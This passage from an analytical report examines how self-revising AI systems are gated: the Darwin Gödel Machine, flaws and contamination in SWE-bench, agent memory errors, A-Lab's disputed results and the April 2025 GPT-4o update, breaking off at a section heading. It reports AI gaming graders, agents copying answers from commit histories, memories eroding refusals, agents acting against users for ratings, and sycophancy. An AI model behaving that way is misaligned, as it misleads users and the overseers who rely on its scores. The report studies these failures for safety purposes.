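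A more basic problem is that some valid revisions must break old behaviour. Suppose a shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, and 10 of the 100 test cases its assistant passes still count the old answer as correct. A correct update would then fail all ten. With a cap of 5%, SAGE would reject the update no matter what else it fixed. Without the cap, and with λ = 2, the update would need nearly 40 wins elsewhere to pass. The Self-Healing Harness would reject it if even one of those ten cases came up in replay and scored lower.

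The old behaviour may also have been wrong from the start. The tests can miss real losses too. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs, the accepted edits raised SpreadsheetBench scores from 40.4% to 78.9%. One of the new instructions told the agent to write calculated values into cells even if the user's request mentioned a formula, because the grader reads only the values. A user who wanted a formula would get a number that doesn't update when the data changes, but neither SkillOpt nor SAGE would count this as a regression.

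These tests would also make the instruction hard to remove. If a later edit made the agent write formulas again, the grader might find no calculated value in the cell and mark the task as failed. SAGE would then count each failure as a regression, and a larger λ would make the error harder to remove.

A no-regression rule therefore needs a way to correct the protected cases. The proposer must not control these corrections, because it could then delete any test its edits fail. Zhang's system offers a partial model, since each candidate is labelled with the kinds of failure it is meant to fix, and the gate checks whether the fixes match. The label could also list the old behaviour the candidate is meant to change. Someone outside the loop could then decide whether those cases should stay protected before the gate counts them.

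## A coding agent judged by a public benchmark (the Darwin Gödel Machine)

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which Zhang and colleagues built in 2025 as a practical alternative to the Gödel machine, is a coding agent that edits its own program. Its scores on a public benchmark guide the search for better versions. The gates described so far compare a candidate with one incumbent and keep only one, whereas the DGM usually keeps both.

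### An archive instead of an incumbent

The DGM stores its versions in an archive, which at first holds one simple agent. That agent has a fixed language model and two tools, a command line and a file editor. Each round has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
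3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can no longer edit code, the system discards it.
5. Otherwise the child joins the archive, and promising children attempt more tasks. On SWE-bench, the more expensive of two benchmarks, a working child attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks among the best two agents, it attempts another 140.

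A child can therefore join the archive with a lower score than its parent. The score matters in the first step, where each agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to a weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

A childless agent that solves 50% of its tasks has a weight of 0.5, and one that solves 20% has a weight of 0.047. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, so the system is about equally likely to pick either.

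Zhang and colleagues compared this arrangement with three simpler ones, each over 80 rounds:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent writes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The last row is equivalent to accepting every edit that leaves the agent working, and it made almost no progress. Always building on the best agent did better, but still worse than the DGM. The best SWE-bench agent descended from two versions that had scored below their own parents, and a rule that accepts only higher-scoring edits would have rejected both.

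The SWE-bench comparison seems to be based on one run of each version, since a DGM run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. There is more evidence for the Polyglot result, which averaged 40.7% over three runs with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

### What the score gains were worth

SWE-bench here means SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. Polyglot consists of programming exercises in six languages. The DGM's edits mostly added general tools and procedures, such as viewing selected lines of a file, replacing text without rewriting the whole file, and making several attempts and choosing the best.

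The highest score in an archive is prone to the winner's curse, and the Polyglot results give an idea of its size. The score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark of 225 tasks. If the best agent solved the same 19 of the 50 tasks both times, it solved about 29% of the tasks not used in the search, which is still about twice the starting agent's score. The 50% score on SWE-bench has no such correction, because it comes from tasks used in the search.

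Zhang and colleagues also tested the best agents with other models and on the other benchmark:

| Evolved on | Tested on | Model | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | Usual model | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Usual model | 20.0% | 24.5% |
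| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The third row is the best evidence against benchmark overfitting. An agent evolved without Polyglot scored within two points of the one evolved on it. The first two rows are weaker evidence because they change the model but keep the same tasks.

The last two rows suggest the opposite. With a new model, the Polyglot agent solved only about three more of the 225 tasks than the starting agent. Zhang and colleagues read this as improvement that generalises across models, but three tasks is well within noise, and most of the Polyglot gain may have depended on o3-mini. The gains transferred better between programming languages. A version evolved only on Python exercises did about as well in the other languages as one evolved on all six.

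The search also had more access to the test than a careful gate would allow. The model that proposed improvements received the benchmark's private tests and their results. Zhang and colleagues instructed it to propose improvements that would help on any project, and they found no edits tailored to particular tests when they read the changes. But about three-quarters of the 200 SWE-bench tasks came from a single project, Django, so an edit that mainly suited Django could have looked general. In a separate experiment, they saw a candidate satisfy a measure without doing the task it was meant to check.

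### Successors in 2026

The DGM's scores are now out of date. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the starting agent used a small open model and solved 68.3% of 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks before any evolution.

Later systems mostly changed how the search uses its evidence. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by its own results and those of all its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this measure as an approximation to the ideal of the original Gödel machine, which also had to count the value of later rewrites. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports an accompanying theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing an agent's long-run potential exactly would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. A real search has to estimate that potential from noisy task results.

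Liu and colleagues kept the Huxley machine's search and gave the proposer better evidence. The DGM's proposer learns from one failure at a time, while theirs can also compare two agents' attempts at the same task, or one agent's attempts at two different tasks, which helps separate a recurring weakness from a one-off failure. The archive already contains records of these attempts, so the comparisons need no extra test runs.

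Other successors change parts that the DGM kept fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a system that can edit its own procedure for making modifications. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) cites a Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluators evolve along with the agents, so it lacks the fixed evaluator that the Statistical Gödel Machine's guarantee depends on. AIDE² tests more cautiously. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), it keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation.

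### The tests themselves can be wrong

A larger sample or a stricter threshold cannot correct a faulty benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

Each SWE-bench problem comes from a bug report that a project's developers have already resolved. The agent sees the report and the old code. Its fix succeeds if it passes the tests that came with the developers' own fix and older tests that check for regressions. Three experts reviewed each problem in the Verified set before OpenAI released it in 2024.

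For the audit, OpenAI chose 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

- In 49, the tests demanded details that the report never mentioned. One fix for a Python code checker had to include a function called "get_annotation", and a correct solution with any other name failed.
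- In 26, the tests checked for extra functionality. One problem described a single fault in a mathematics library, but the tests covered three.
- The other seven had various other faults.

The audit covered only problems that a strong model struggled with, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If none of them were solvable from the report alone, an agent without inside knowledge could score at most about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up only six points in six months.

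Repeated runs can average out noise, but they don't correct these errors, because a faulty test gives the same wrong result every time. If an edit made the agent better at guessing hidden function names, a paired test such as PACE would count it as an improvement, and the gate could accept it with high confidence.

### Models that had seen the answers

OpenAI also found contamination. Its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only" that the problem description did not specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

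To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem in the set. GPT-5 could see the developers' fix and had up to 15 turns to vary its approach. A second model judged how much the answers revealed, and another check made sure that GPT-5 had not given the solution away. All three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce details of some problems or fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited one fix when given only the problem's ID number.

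The four contaminated problems that OpenAI describes are all among the 200 that the DGM used, although the DGM's model, the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, may not have memorised them. Memory alone could not explain the rise from 20% to 50%, because every version in the search used the same model. But an edit to the agent can help it make use of fixes the model remembers. If the model produces a remembered fix in one attempt out of five, an agent that makes several attempts and picks the best will pass more often, and we cannot tell this from better programming by looking at the score.

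### The replacement benchmark had similar faults

In February, OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) presented as resistant to contamination. OpenAI's probes had found some contamination there too, but much less, and no model had reproduced a complete fix from memory. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the advice.

Scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* used an automated filter to identify 286 suspect tasks. Agents investigated these tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, which classed 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and their reviews classed 249 as broken (34.1%).

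The two reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents named it in 4.1%. This is the more dangerous kind of error for a gate because it rewards edits that make the agent stop early. Both reviews looked only at the suspect tasks, so they could have missed faults in tasks that the filter did not flag.

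*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* (2026), an independent audit of the whole set, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% isn't directly comparable because it also included tasks that were too easy to pass.

### How to look for contamination

Developers can look for contamination in several ways, and each leaves gaps:

- **Text overlap.** The developer searches the training data for long passages that also appear in the test. This misses paraphrases and translations, and outsiders usually cannot run it because they do not have the training data. With SWE-bench it can also miss the answer in its most common form, which is the project's own later code and release notes.
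- **Marker strings.** The benchmark's makers put a unique string of characters in every file, so that developers can filter those files out of training data. If a model can complete the string, the files got through. The method fails if someone copies the problems without the string, and the projects from which SWE-bench took its problems never contained one. OpenAI recommends strict filtering by these strings, and password protection for published test sets.
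- **Memorisation probes.** An examiner tries to make the model recite the problem or its solution, as OpenAI did. Success is strong evidence of exposure, but failure proves little, since a model may use information that it does not recite. A probe also doesn't reveal how many points the exposure was worth.
- **Reworded problems.** The tester changes names, numbers or phrasing and checks whether the score drops. A model that remembers the method of solution may do equally well on the new wording, so the test misses that kind of exposure. A drop is also ambiguous if the rewording made the problem harder.
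- **Tasks dated after training.** A model cannot have trained on a problem that did not yet exist. But the developer's stated cut-off date may be wrong, new problems may closely resemble old ones, and a lower score on them may only mean that they are harder. The tasks also go out of date when the next model trains on newer data.

In a self-revising system, even a test set that was absent from the model's training data becomes a development set once the component that proposes revisions starts to learn from it.

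An agent can also find the answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the logs of past code changes. None of the methods above is designed to catch this. The benchmark's maintainers have to remove later commits from the test environment or read the record of what the agent did.

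### Checking an edit for copied answers

Even if the underlying model is free of contamination, a proposer that has seen the answers can copy them into the agent's instructions.

In *HarnessEvolve*, Jiang, Chu and colleagues (2026) check for this directly. The risk is high in their system because it deliberately uses the answers. Before the search starts, the agent attempts each training question with access to the correct answer, and an evaluator rejects attempts that merely repeat it. When the agent later fails the question without the answer, the proposer looks for the first step where the two attempts differ.

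Each proposed edit then goes through two gates. In the quality gate, a language model rates from 0 to 1 how much the edit embeds failed questions and their answers, and the gate rejects any edit rated above 0.8. It also rejects any edit that adds more than five worked examples to a single file. The proposer receives the reason for a rejection and can revise the edit up to three times.

The performance gate tests the edit on the current batch of 40 questions and on the two batches before it. Jiang and colleagues say the edit must improve results on the current batch, but they set the required margin to zero, so a tie is enough under their formula. The edit may lose at most one question on each earlier batch. After a full pass through the training questions, the system tests all accepted versions on a separate validation set and keeps the best.

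On questions about cloud network equipment, the agent's test accuracy rose from 43.4% to 86.9%. Without the quality gate, it reached only 80.1%. The 6.8-point difference suggests that the gate stopped edits that would have helped only on the training questions. This evidence is thin because it comes from one model and one private dataset, and the experiment removed the check for answers and the limit on examples together. The comparison with correct attempts mattered more than the gate, since accuracy fell to 57.8% without it.

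Some copied material can still pass. An edit that the judge rates at 0.7 is acceptable, and the limit of five examples is per edit, so examples can accumulate over many rounds. The proposer may also learn from the rejection explanations how to phrase a leak so that the judge misses it.

### Evidence that reusing a test often does little harm

In theory, reusing test data can cause much worse overfitting than researchers have found in practice. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) checked an image-recognition test that researchers had reused for almost a decade. Recht and colleagues built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on it, which at first looks like overfitting.

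But the models kept nearly the same ranking, and those that had gained most on the old test gained even more on the new one. If researchers had merely adapted to the old images, the latest models should have lost their lead. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) studied more than 100 Kaggle competitions. Entrants could check their progress repeatedly on a public leaderboard, but a separate test set, used only once, decided the final ranking. The public and final scores mostly agreed, and the study found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

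This favors gates, because a gate can work with scores that are too high as long as they put two versions in the right order. But it may not apply to systems like the DGM. The old ImageNet test has 50,000 images, so a score of 75% has a standard error of about 0.2 points. With 60 coding tasks and a score of 50%, the standard error is 6.5 points, so a search can gain far more from luck. The DGM's proposer also read the private tests, whereas Kaggle entrants saw only their scores on the public set.

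Recent experiments with automated search give mixed results. Liu and colleagues evolved agents on 60 Polyglot tasks, froze them, and then tested them on two other benchmarks:

| Agent | Polyglot (used in the search) | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unevolved | 50.8% | 16.7% | 41.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 77.9% | 13.3% | 43.3% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 93.2% | 26.7% | 55.0% |

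The Huxley machine's agent gained 27 points on the tasks it searched with but showed no clear gain elsewhere. The Mendel machine's agent gained 42 points on Polyglot and 10 to 13 on the other benchmarks, so a fair part of its improvement carried over. Each result comes from a small subset of tasks and few runs. If the SWE-bench Pro subset had 60 tasks, the Huxley agent's loss there was two tasks. The faults in SWE-bench Pro also affect these figures.

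An agent can also score low on a different benchmark because the new tasks need different skills, even if it has not overfitted the old ones. The DGM's full Polyglot test is closer to the Kaggle design because the extra tasks came from the same source. On that test, the gain shrank by about a third. In Hu and Tang's prompt-editing loops, scores were also much less inflated when the question set was larger.

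Recht and colleagues built a new test the same way as the old one and checked whether the versions kept their order. None of these experiments does this. For a self-editing agent, it would require collecting new problems from the same projects and running every accepted version in the agent's line on them.

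## Learning from faulty records (agent memory and an autonomous laboratory)

Many agents save a record of each task they finish and look up similar ones when a new task arrives. These records can be wrong, and the agent will still treat them as evidence. Often no gate checks them, even though each one changes how the agent behaves afterwards.

### How one error becomes several

Suppose an agent answers clinicians' questions about hospital records by writing short database programs. For each new question, it retrieves the four most similar past questions and uses the programs it wrote for them as examples.

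1. A clinician asks how many patients took a certain drug. The agent's program counts prescriptions, so a patient with three prescriptions counts three times. The agent saves the question and the program.
2. Another clinician asks the same about a second drug. The agent retrieves the first record, adapts its program, gives another wrong number and saves that too.
3. A third clinician asks about a third drug. Two of the four retrieved examples now count prescriptions, and they agree with each other. The agent counts prescriptions again and saves a third faulty record.

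Anyone who looked through the memory would find three records in support of the same method, but all three come from one mistake.

Whether the error spreads or dies out depends on three quantities:

new faulty records per faulty record = times retrieved × chance of copying the fault × share that the gate lets through

If the agent saves every task and retrieves four records each time, it retrieves each record about four times on average. If half of those retrievals reproduce the fault and there is no gate, one faulty record leads to two more, then four, then eight. A gate that blocks 40% of faulty records only slows this growth, to 1.2 new ones for each old one. A gate that blocks 60% reduces this to 0.8, and the error dies out after an average of five faulty records. A gate can therefore contain an error without catching every copy. The model is crude, and a fault in a common type of question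 would spread faster because the agent would retrieve it more often.

### Saving everything or only what passes a check

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the choice of records matters, using three agents that ran mostly on the small model GPT-4o-mini. One answers questions about hospital records, as in the example above, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on networked devices. Each agent started with 100 or 180 records in its memory and worked through between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks.

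The researchers compared four rules for saving finished tasks. The strictest saved a task only if the result matched the known correct answer, to simulate a careful human reviewer. The table gives the success rate, with the final number of records in brackets.

| What the agent saves | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.89% (100) | 40.53% (180) | 60.25% (100) |
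| Everything | 13.04% (2,411) | 32.48% (2,125) | 60.00% (1,300) |
| What a language model approves | 31.35% (1,881) | 37.03% (1,161) | 60.67% (1,083) |
| What agrees with the correct answer | 38.86% (1,012) | 50.94% (1,178) | 63.33% (860) |

On the hospital records and driving tasks, the agents that saved everything did worse than agents that learned nothing. On the network attack tasks, the scores for the first three rules are too close to tell apart, because a score on 1,200 tasks has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

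The language model was poor at judging which records were correct. On the hospital-records task, it approved about 1,780 new records, but the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly, so at least 58% of the approved records must have been wrong. The agent still did nearly twice as well as it did with a fixed memory. On the driving task, the same kind of check left the agent 3.5 points below its score with a fixed memory. Learning with a weak check may therefore be better or worse than not learning. The results with the strict rule show what a very reliable reviewer could achieve, but that rule needs an answer key, which most deployed agents don't have.

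Xiong and colleagues also looked at why bad records do harm. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the old output, even with larger models. As the memory grows, it contains closer matches, so the agent copies more, whether the records are right or wrong.

To isolate the effect of errors, the researchers let the driving agent retrieve the same examples but replaced the saved paths with the true ones. The agent immediately did better than the ordinary version. Its lead grew during the run when the memory included everything or whatever the language model approved. Under the strict rule, the lead shrank, and the ordinary version was slightly ahead after about 2,000 tasks.

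### Deleting records that give bad guidance

The system has a second chance to catch a bad record when the agent uses it. Xiong and colleagues tried deleting records based on the results of the tasks they guided. Once the agent has retrieved a record more than a set number of times, the system averages the scores of those tasks and deletes the record if the average is too low. If the set number is five and the threshold is 0.5, for instance, the system would delete a record that guided six tasks, only two of them successful.

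They also tried deleting records that the agent had rarely retrieved in a recent period, and then combined the two rules. (Their formula for the combination deletes a record only if it fails both tests. But the combined rule usually left a smaller memory than either rule alone, so in practice it probably deleted records that failed either one.)

| Judge of results | Records deleted | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
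|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | None | 38.89% | 50.94% | 63.33% |
| Correct answers | Rarely used | 39.04% | 50.94% | 61.83% |
| Correct answers | Poor results | 42.65% | 51.81% | 67.67% |
| Correct answers | Both kinds | 42.88% | 49.81% | 63.50% |
| Language model | None | 31.35% | 37.04% | 60.67% |
| Language model | Rarely used | 30.30% | 36.39% | 59.58% |
| Language model | Poor results | 32.04% | 34.02% | 53.08% |
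| Language model | Both kinds | 29.52% | 35.63% | 53.83% |

Deleting records with poor results helped all three agents when the judge was reliable, but with the language model as judge, deletion lowered the network agent's score by 7.6 points. Xiong and colleagues think the judge sometimes rated good records as poor.

A correct record can still be a bad example if it looks similar to a new task that needs a different approach. This may explain the gains with the reliable judge, even though the strict rule had already kept wrong answers out. The deleted records on hospital questions fit this explanation. They resembled the new questions about as closely as the surviving records did, but the agent's answers matched the answers in the deleted records much less closely than those in the surviving ones.

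Deleting rarely used records had little effect on success but saved a lot of space. With both rules and the reliable judge, the hospital agent's memory shrank from 1,012 records to 248 while its accuracy rose by 4 points. But how often a record is used doesn't show whether it is correct, so deleting rarely used records leaves in place any faulty ones that the agent retrieves often.

### Useful memories that weaken safety

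A record can also be accurate and helpful for the kind of task it came from while making the agent less safe elsewhere. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and write down the strategies it learned. They then asked it to write harmful programs, with and without those strategies. With them, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

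The weights of the agent's model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, did not change, and the strategies came from ordinary bug fixing. A gate that tested only whether the strategies helped to fix bugs could have approved them all. The comparison does not show which feature of the strategies mattered, and some of the effect may come from the longer prompt. When the researchers told the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself, the refusal rate recovered to 66.9%, still far below the original level.

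In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories of past actions and the feedback they had received, for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The seven models tested took no unsafe actions without the histories, but with them, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro acted against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. One medical agent reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, these rates measure how models respond to a misleading memory and provide little evidence of how often one arises.

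In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, an agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with good ratings. The researchers checked the agent on only ten queries every ten rounds, so the size of the jump is uncertain, but a developer watching for a gradual decline would have had no warning.

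### Checks on entries and their descendants

Most other checks depend on labelling each entry with its source. A label can record whether a statement came from a user, a tool or the agent's own inference, and which earlier entries the agent was using when it wrote the entry. In the hospital example, the labels would show that the second and third records drew on the first, so the three count as one piece of evidence. Labels also help when an agent misremembers what it is allowed to do. Gong and colleagues cite EAL-Bench, a test that links false memories of permission to unauthorised actions. If every remembered permission had to reference the message that granted it, the agent could check that message before acting.

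Something other than the agent's own judgement has to verify an entry, because a label does not make it true. For the drug question, another program could count distinct patient numbers and compare the totals. A successful trial run is weak verification if someone has planted the material, because malicious code can stay inactive until a particular input triggers it. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to turn them into reusable tools. The best of six models refused only 7.28% of the samples. Instructing it to assess safety first raised its refusals to 69.0%.

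Checking an entry only when it is made may not be enough. In a test of tools that agents had written themselves, an average of 65.5% of later uses were unsafe. Some tools were faulty from the start, while others were sound but applied unsafely. In a related example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data and later used it on medical data, where it left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. Shao and colleagues recommend scanning a new tool before the agent saves it and checking it again before each use in a new setting, though they have not tested this procedure.

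A system can quarantine a new entry by saving it but not letting the agent use it as evidence until something confirms it. Gong and colleagues describe MemTX, which separates writing a memory from accepting it as a belief and records the entry's source and dependencies. Tayebati and colleagues' agents instead followed a new rule while the gate was still testing it. This makes a useful rule available sooner, but a bad one can produce further records before the gate rejects it.

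An expiry date limits how long an undetected error can spread and removes entries that are no longer true. Xiong and colleagues simulated a changing workload by presenting three different groups of tasks in sequence. On hospital records, the combination of deletion rules did better than deletion by results alone, which suggests that clearing out unused records helps when the work changes. But an agent may forget a correct lesson about a rare problem before the problem recurs.

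Source labels also help with rollback, since deleting a bad record leaves behind whatever the agent built on it. In the hospital example, the system could use the labels to trace the first record's two copies. But a bad record can have many more descendants than that. If each record helps to produce four others, the fifth generation could contain 1,024 records, in a memory of about 2,400. Many of them may be correct, because the agent had other examples and did not copy the fault, so it is more sensible to quarantine the descendants and recheck them than to delete them all.

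### Training on a model's own output

The same loop can run through training data. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that when each generation of a model trains on the previous one's output, rare cases disappear first and the output eventually degenerates. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the error stays bounded if developers keep the real data and add each generation's output to it. Feng and colleagues found in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) that filtering the output with even an imperfect checker can also prevent collapse. But collapse is a loss of quality, and a filter for quality may miss other kinds of damage. Shao and colleagues found that safety scores fell in models trained on coding tasks the models had set themselves, even where the training data contained nothing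 explicitly harmful. Further safety training raised one model's score only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

### How A-Lab learned from its readings

Physical experiments might seem to protect a system from its own errors, but the system still has to interpret the measurements. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe A-Lab, where robots spent 17 days trying to make compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. For each target compound, the lab worked as follows:

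1. Models trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make it.
2. Robots mixed the starting powders, heated them and ground up the product.
3. An instrument recorded how the product scattered X-rays. The pattern of peaks depends on the crystal structure, and software used it to estimate which compounds the sample contained and in what proportions.
4. If the target made up more than half of the product, the lab counted a success. Otherwise an algorithm used the readings to choose the next recipe.

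The software identified compounds using 100 variants of a neural network, each with half its connections switched off at random. It took the most common answer and used the share of variants that agreed as its confidence. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the variants came from the same training and could share a mistake. A second program then checked how well the identified compounds fitted the pattern.

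The readings also affected later experiments. The lab inferred from a recipe's products which pairs of substances had reacted, and added these reactions, 88 in all, to a database that it consulted from then on. When a recipe would produce the same intermediate products as an earlier failure, the lab skipped the remaining tests, which could shrink the search by up to 80%. But if the lab misread an intermediate product, it could skip a good recipe and never run the experiment that would have revealed the mistake. If it misread a final product, it could stop searching for a way to make a compound that it had not made.

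The learning did produce better recipes for nine targets, six of which had given no yield at first. For CaFe₂P₂O₉, the algorithm raised the yield by about 70% by avoiding two intermediate products that left little energy to drive the final reaction. The experiments also exposed errors in the records the lab started from. Every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ instead produced LaMnO₃, a well-known compound that the calculations had wrongly classed as highly unstable.

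### The dispute over what the lab had made

The original paper reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets, and two more after people reground and reheated samples by hand. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined all 43 and concluded that none was new. In seven of the 43, the target made up less than half of the product. Among the other 36, they found at least one of four errors in 35:

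- In 18 cases, the proposed structure fitted the X-ray pattern so poorly that the fit meant nothing.
- In eight, the structure fitted to the pattern was different from the one predicted.
- In 24, the predicted compound was an ordered version of a known disordered one, and there was no evidence of order.
- In three, the compound was already in the standard database of known crystals.

The only compound without a listed error was CaFe₂P₂O₉, the calcium iron phosphate whose recipe the algorithm had improved.

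In an ordered crystal, each kind of metal atom has its own positions, while in a disordered one two metals share the same positions at random. The calculations behind A-Lab's targets could represent only ordered crystals. One target, Mg₃NiO₄, should show an extra X-ray peak near 21 degrees if it is ordered, but the sample showed none. The size of the sample's repeating unit was also about a quarter of the way from that of magnesium oxide (4.214 ångströms) to that of nickel oxide (4.172). Both results are what chemists would expect if nickel had randomly replaced a quarter of the magnesium in magnesium oxide, which gives a material they have studied for years.

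In other cases, even an expert could not settle the question from the X-ray pattern. A-Lab reported five compounds of lead and antimony with a third metal. In three of them, the metals that might be ordered scatter X-rays so similarly that any order would be very hard to see. Leeman and colleagues argue that the simplest explanation is that A-Lab made known disordered materials. They attribute the problem partly to a habit of looking only for evidence of the target, without ruling out known compounds that would explain the same pattern. Their own fits are also limited because they reconstructed the data from published graphs, and they don't claim that the fits are definitive.

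Robert Palgrave, one of the critics, first raised the objections on the social network X. Gerbrand Ceder, who helped lead the A-Lab project, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023, before the critique appeared in a journal. According to Chemistry World, he offered more data to support the claim that the lab had made the compounds, and said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can do. He conceded that "a human can perform a higher-quality refinement", meaning a more careful fit to the X-ray data. VentureBeat reports that the new evidence supported the presence of the right ingredients. That does not answer the main objection, because the ordered and disordered versions of a compound have the same ingredients.

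### Why the count fell from 41 to 36

Szymanski and colleagues changed the published count in their *Author Correction* (2026). They removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the lab's training data by mistake, which left 40 successes from 57 targets. They then reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and found four of the 40 inconclusive, so the current count is 36 from 57, or 63%. Reviewers assessed this reanalysis after the paper was published. The 36 are not the same compounds as the 36 in Leeman and colleagues' list, which includes Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ and the two compounds that people finished by hand.

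The correction also changed what the count means. Szymanski and colleagues now say they meant "new" to describe compounds that were new to the prediction platform, though not necessarily new to science. The corrected paper counts a disordered version of a target as a success. Under that definition, the most common of the four errors no longer affects the count, but the count no longer supports a claim of discovery. The two sides still seem to disagree about how good the fits are. Szymanski and colleagues say that, in all 36 cases, they could fit the pattern satisfactorily only by including the target.

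The four doubtful readings show that the lab's software could assign more confidence to a reading than the data supported. It is unknown whether these readings led to worse recipes, because Leeman and colleagues examined the products but did not trace how the readings affected later experiments. The manual reanalysis did not influence the lab's decisions. If the lab continued from the same database, its operators would need to find out which of the 88 reactions depended on doubtful readings and which recipes the lab had skipped because of them.

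Published records need the same kind of tracing. On PubMed Central, the one-sentence summary above the corrected paper still reports 41 new compounds from 58 targets.

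## User approval as evidence (the GPT-4o update of April 2025)

A-Lab could at least measure its products with an instrument, but chatbot developers often rely on whether users like the answers. In April 2025, OpenAI used users' opinions to train a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and to decide whether to release it. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault called sycophancy, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

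OpenAI's staff designed the changes, tested the candidate model and decided to release it, so this case is an example of a release decision that relied on user feedback, not of a system revising itself. A system that updated itself using the same evidence would face the same problem, without testers to raise doubts.

### What OpenAI changed in training

OpenAI first trains a chat model on large amounts of text, then trains it to imitate good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

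According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

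Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. The main signal scores an honest reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while user ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes that each shift 20% of the weight to ratings would therefore together favor the flattering reply, even though neither would do so alone.

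OpenAI published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can say how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen it in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### The checks before release

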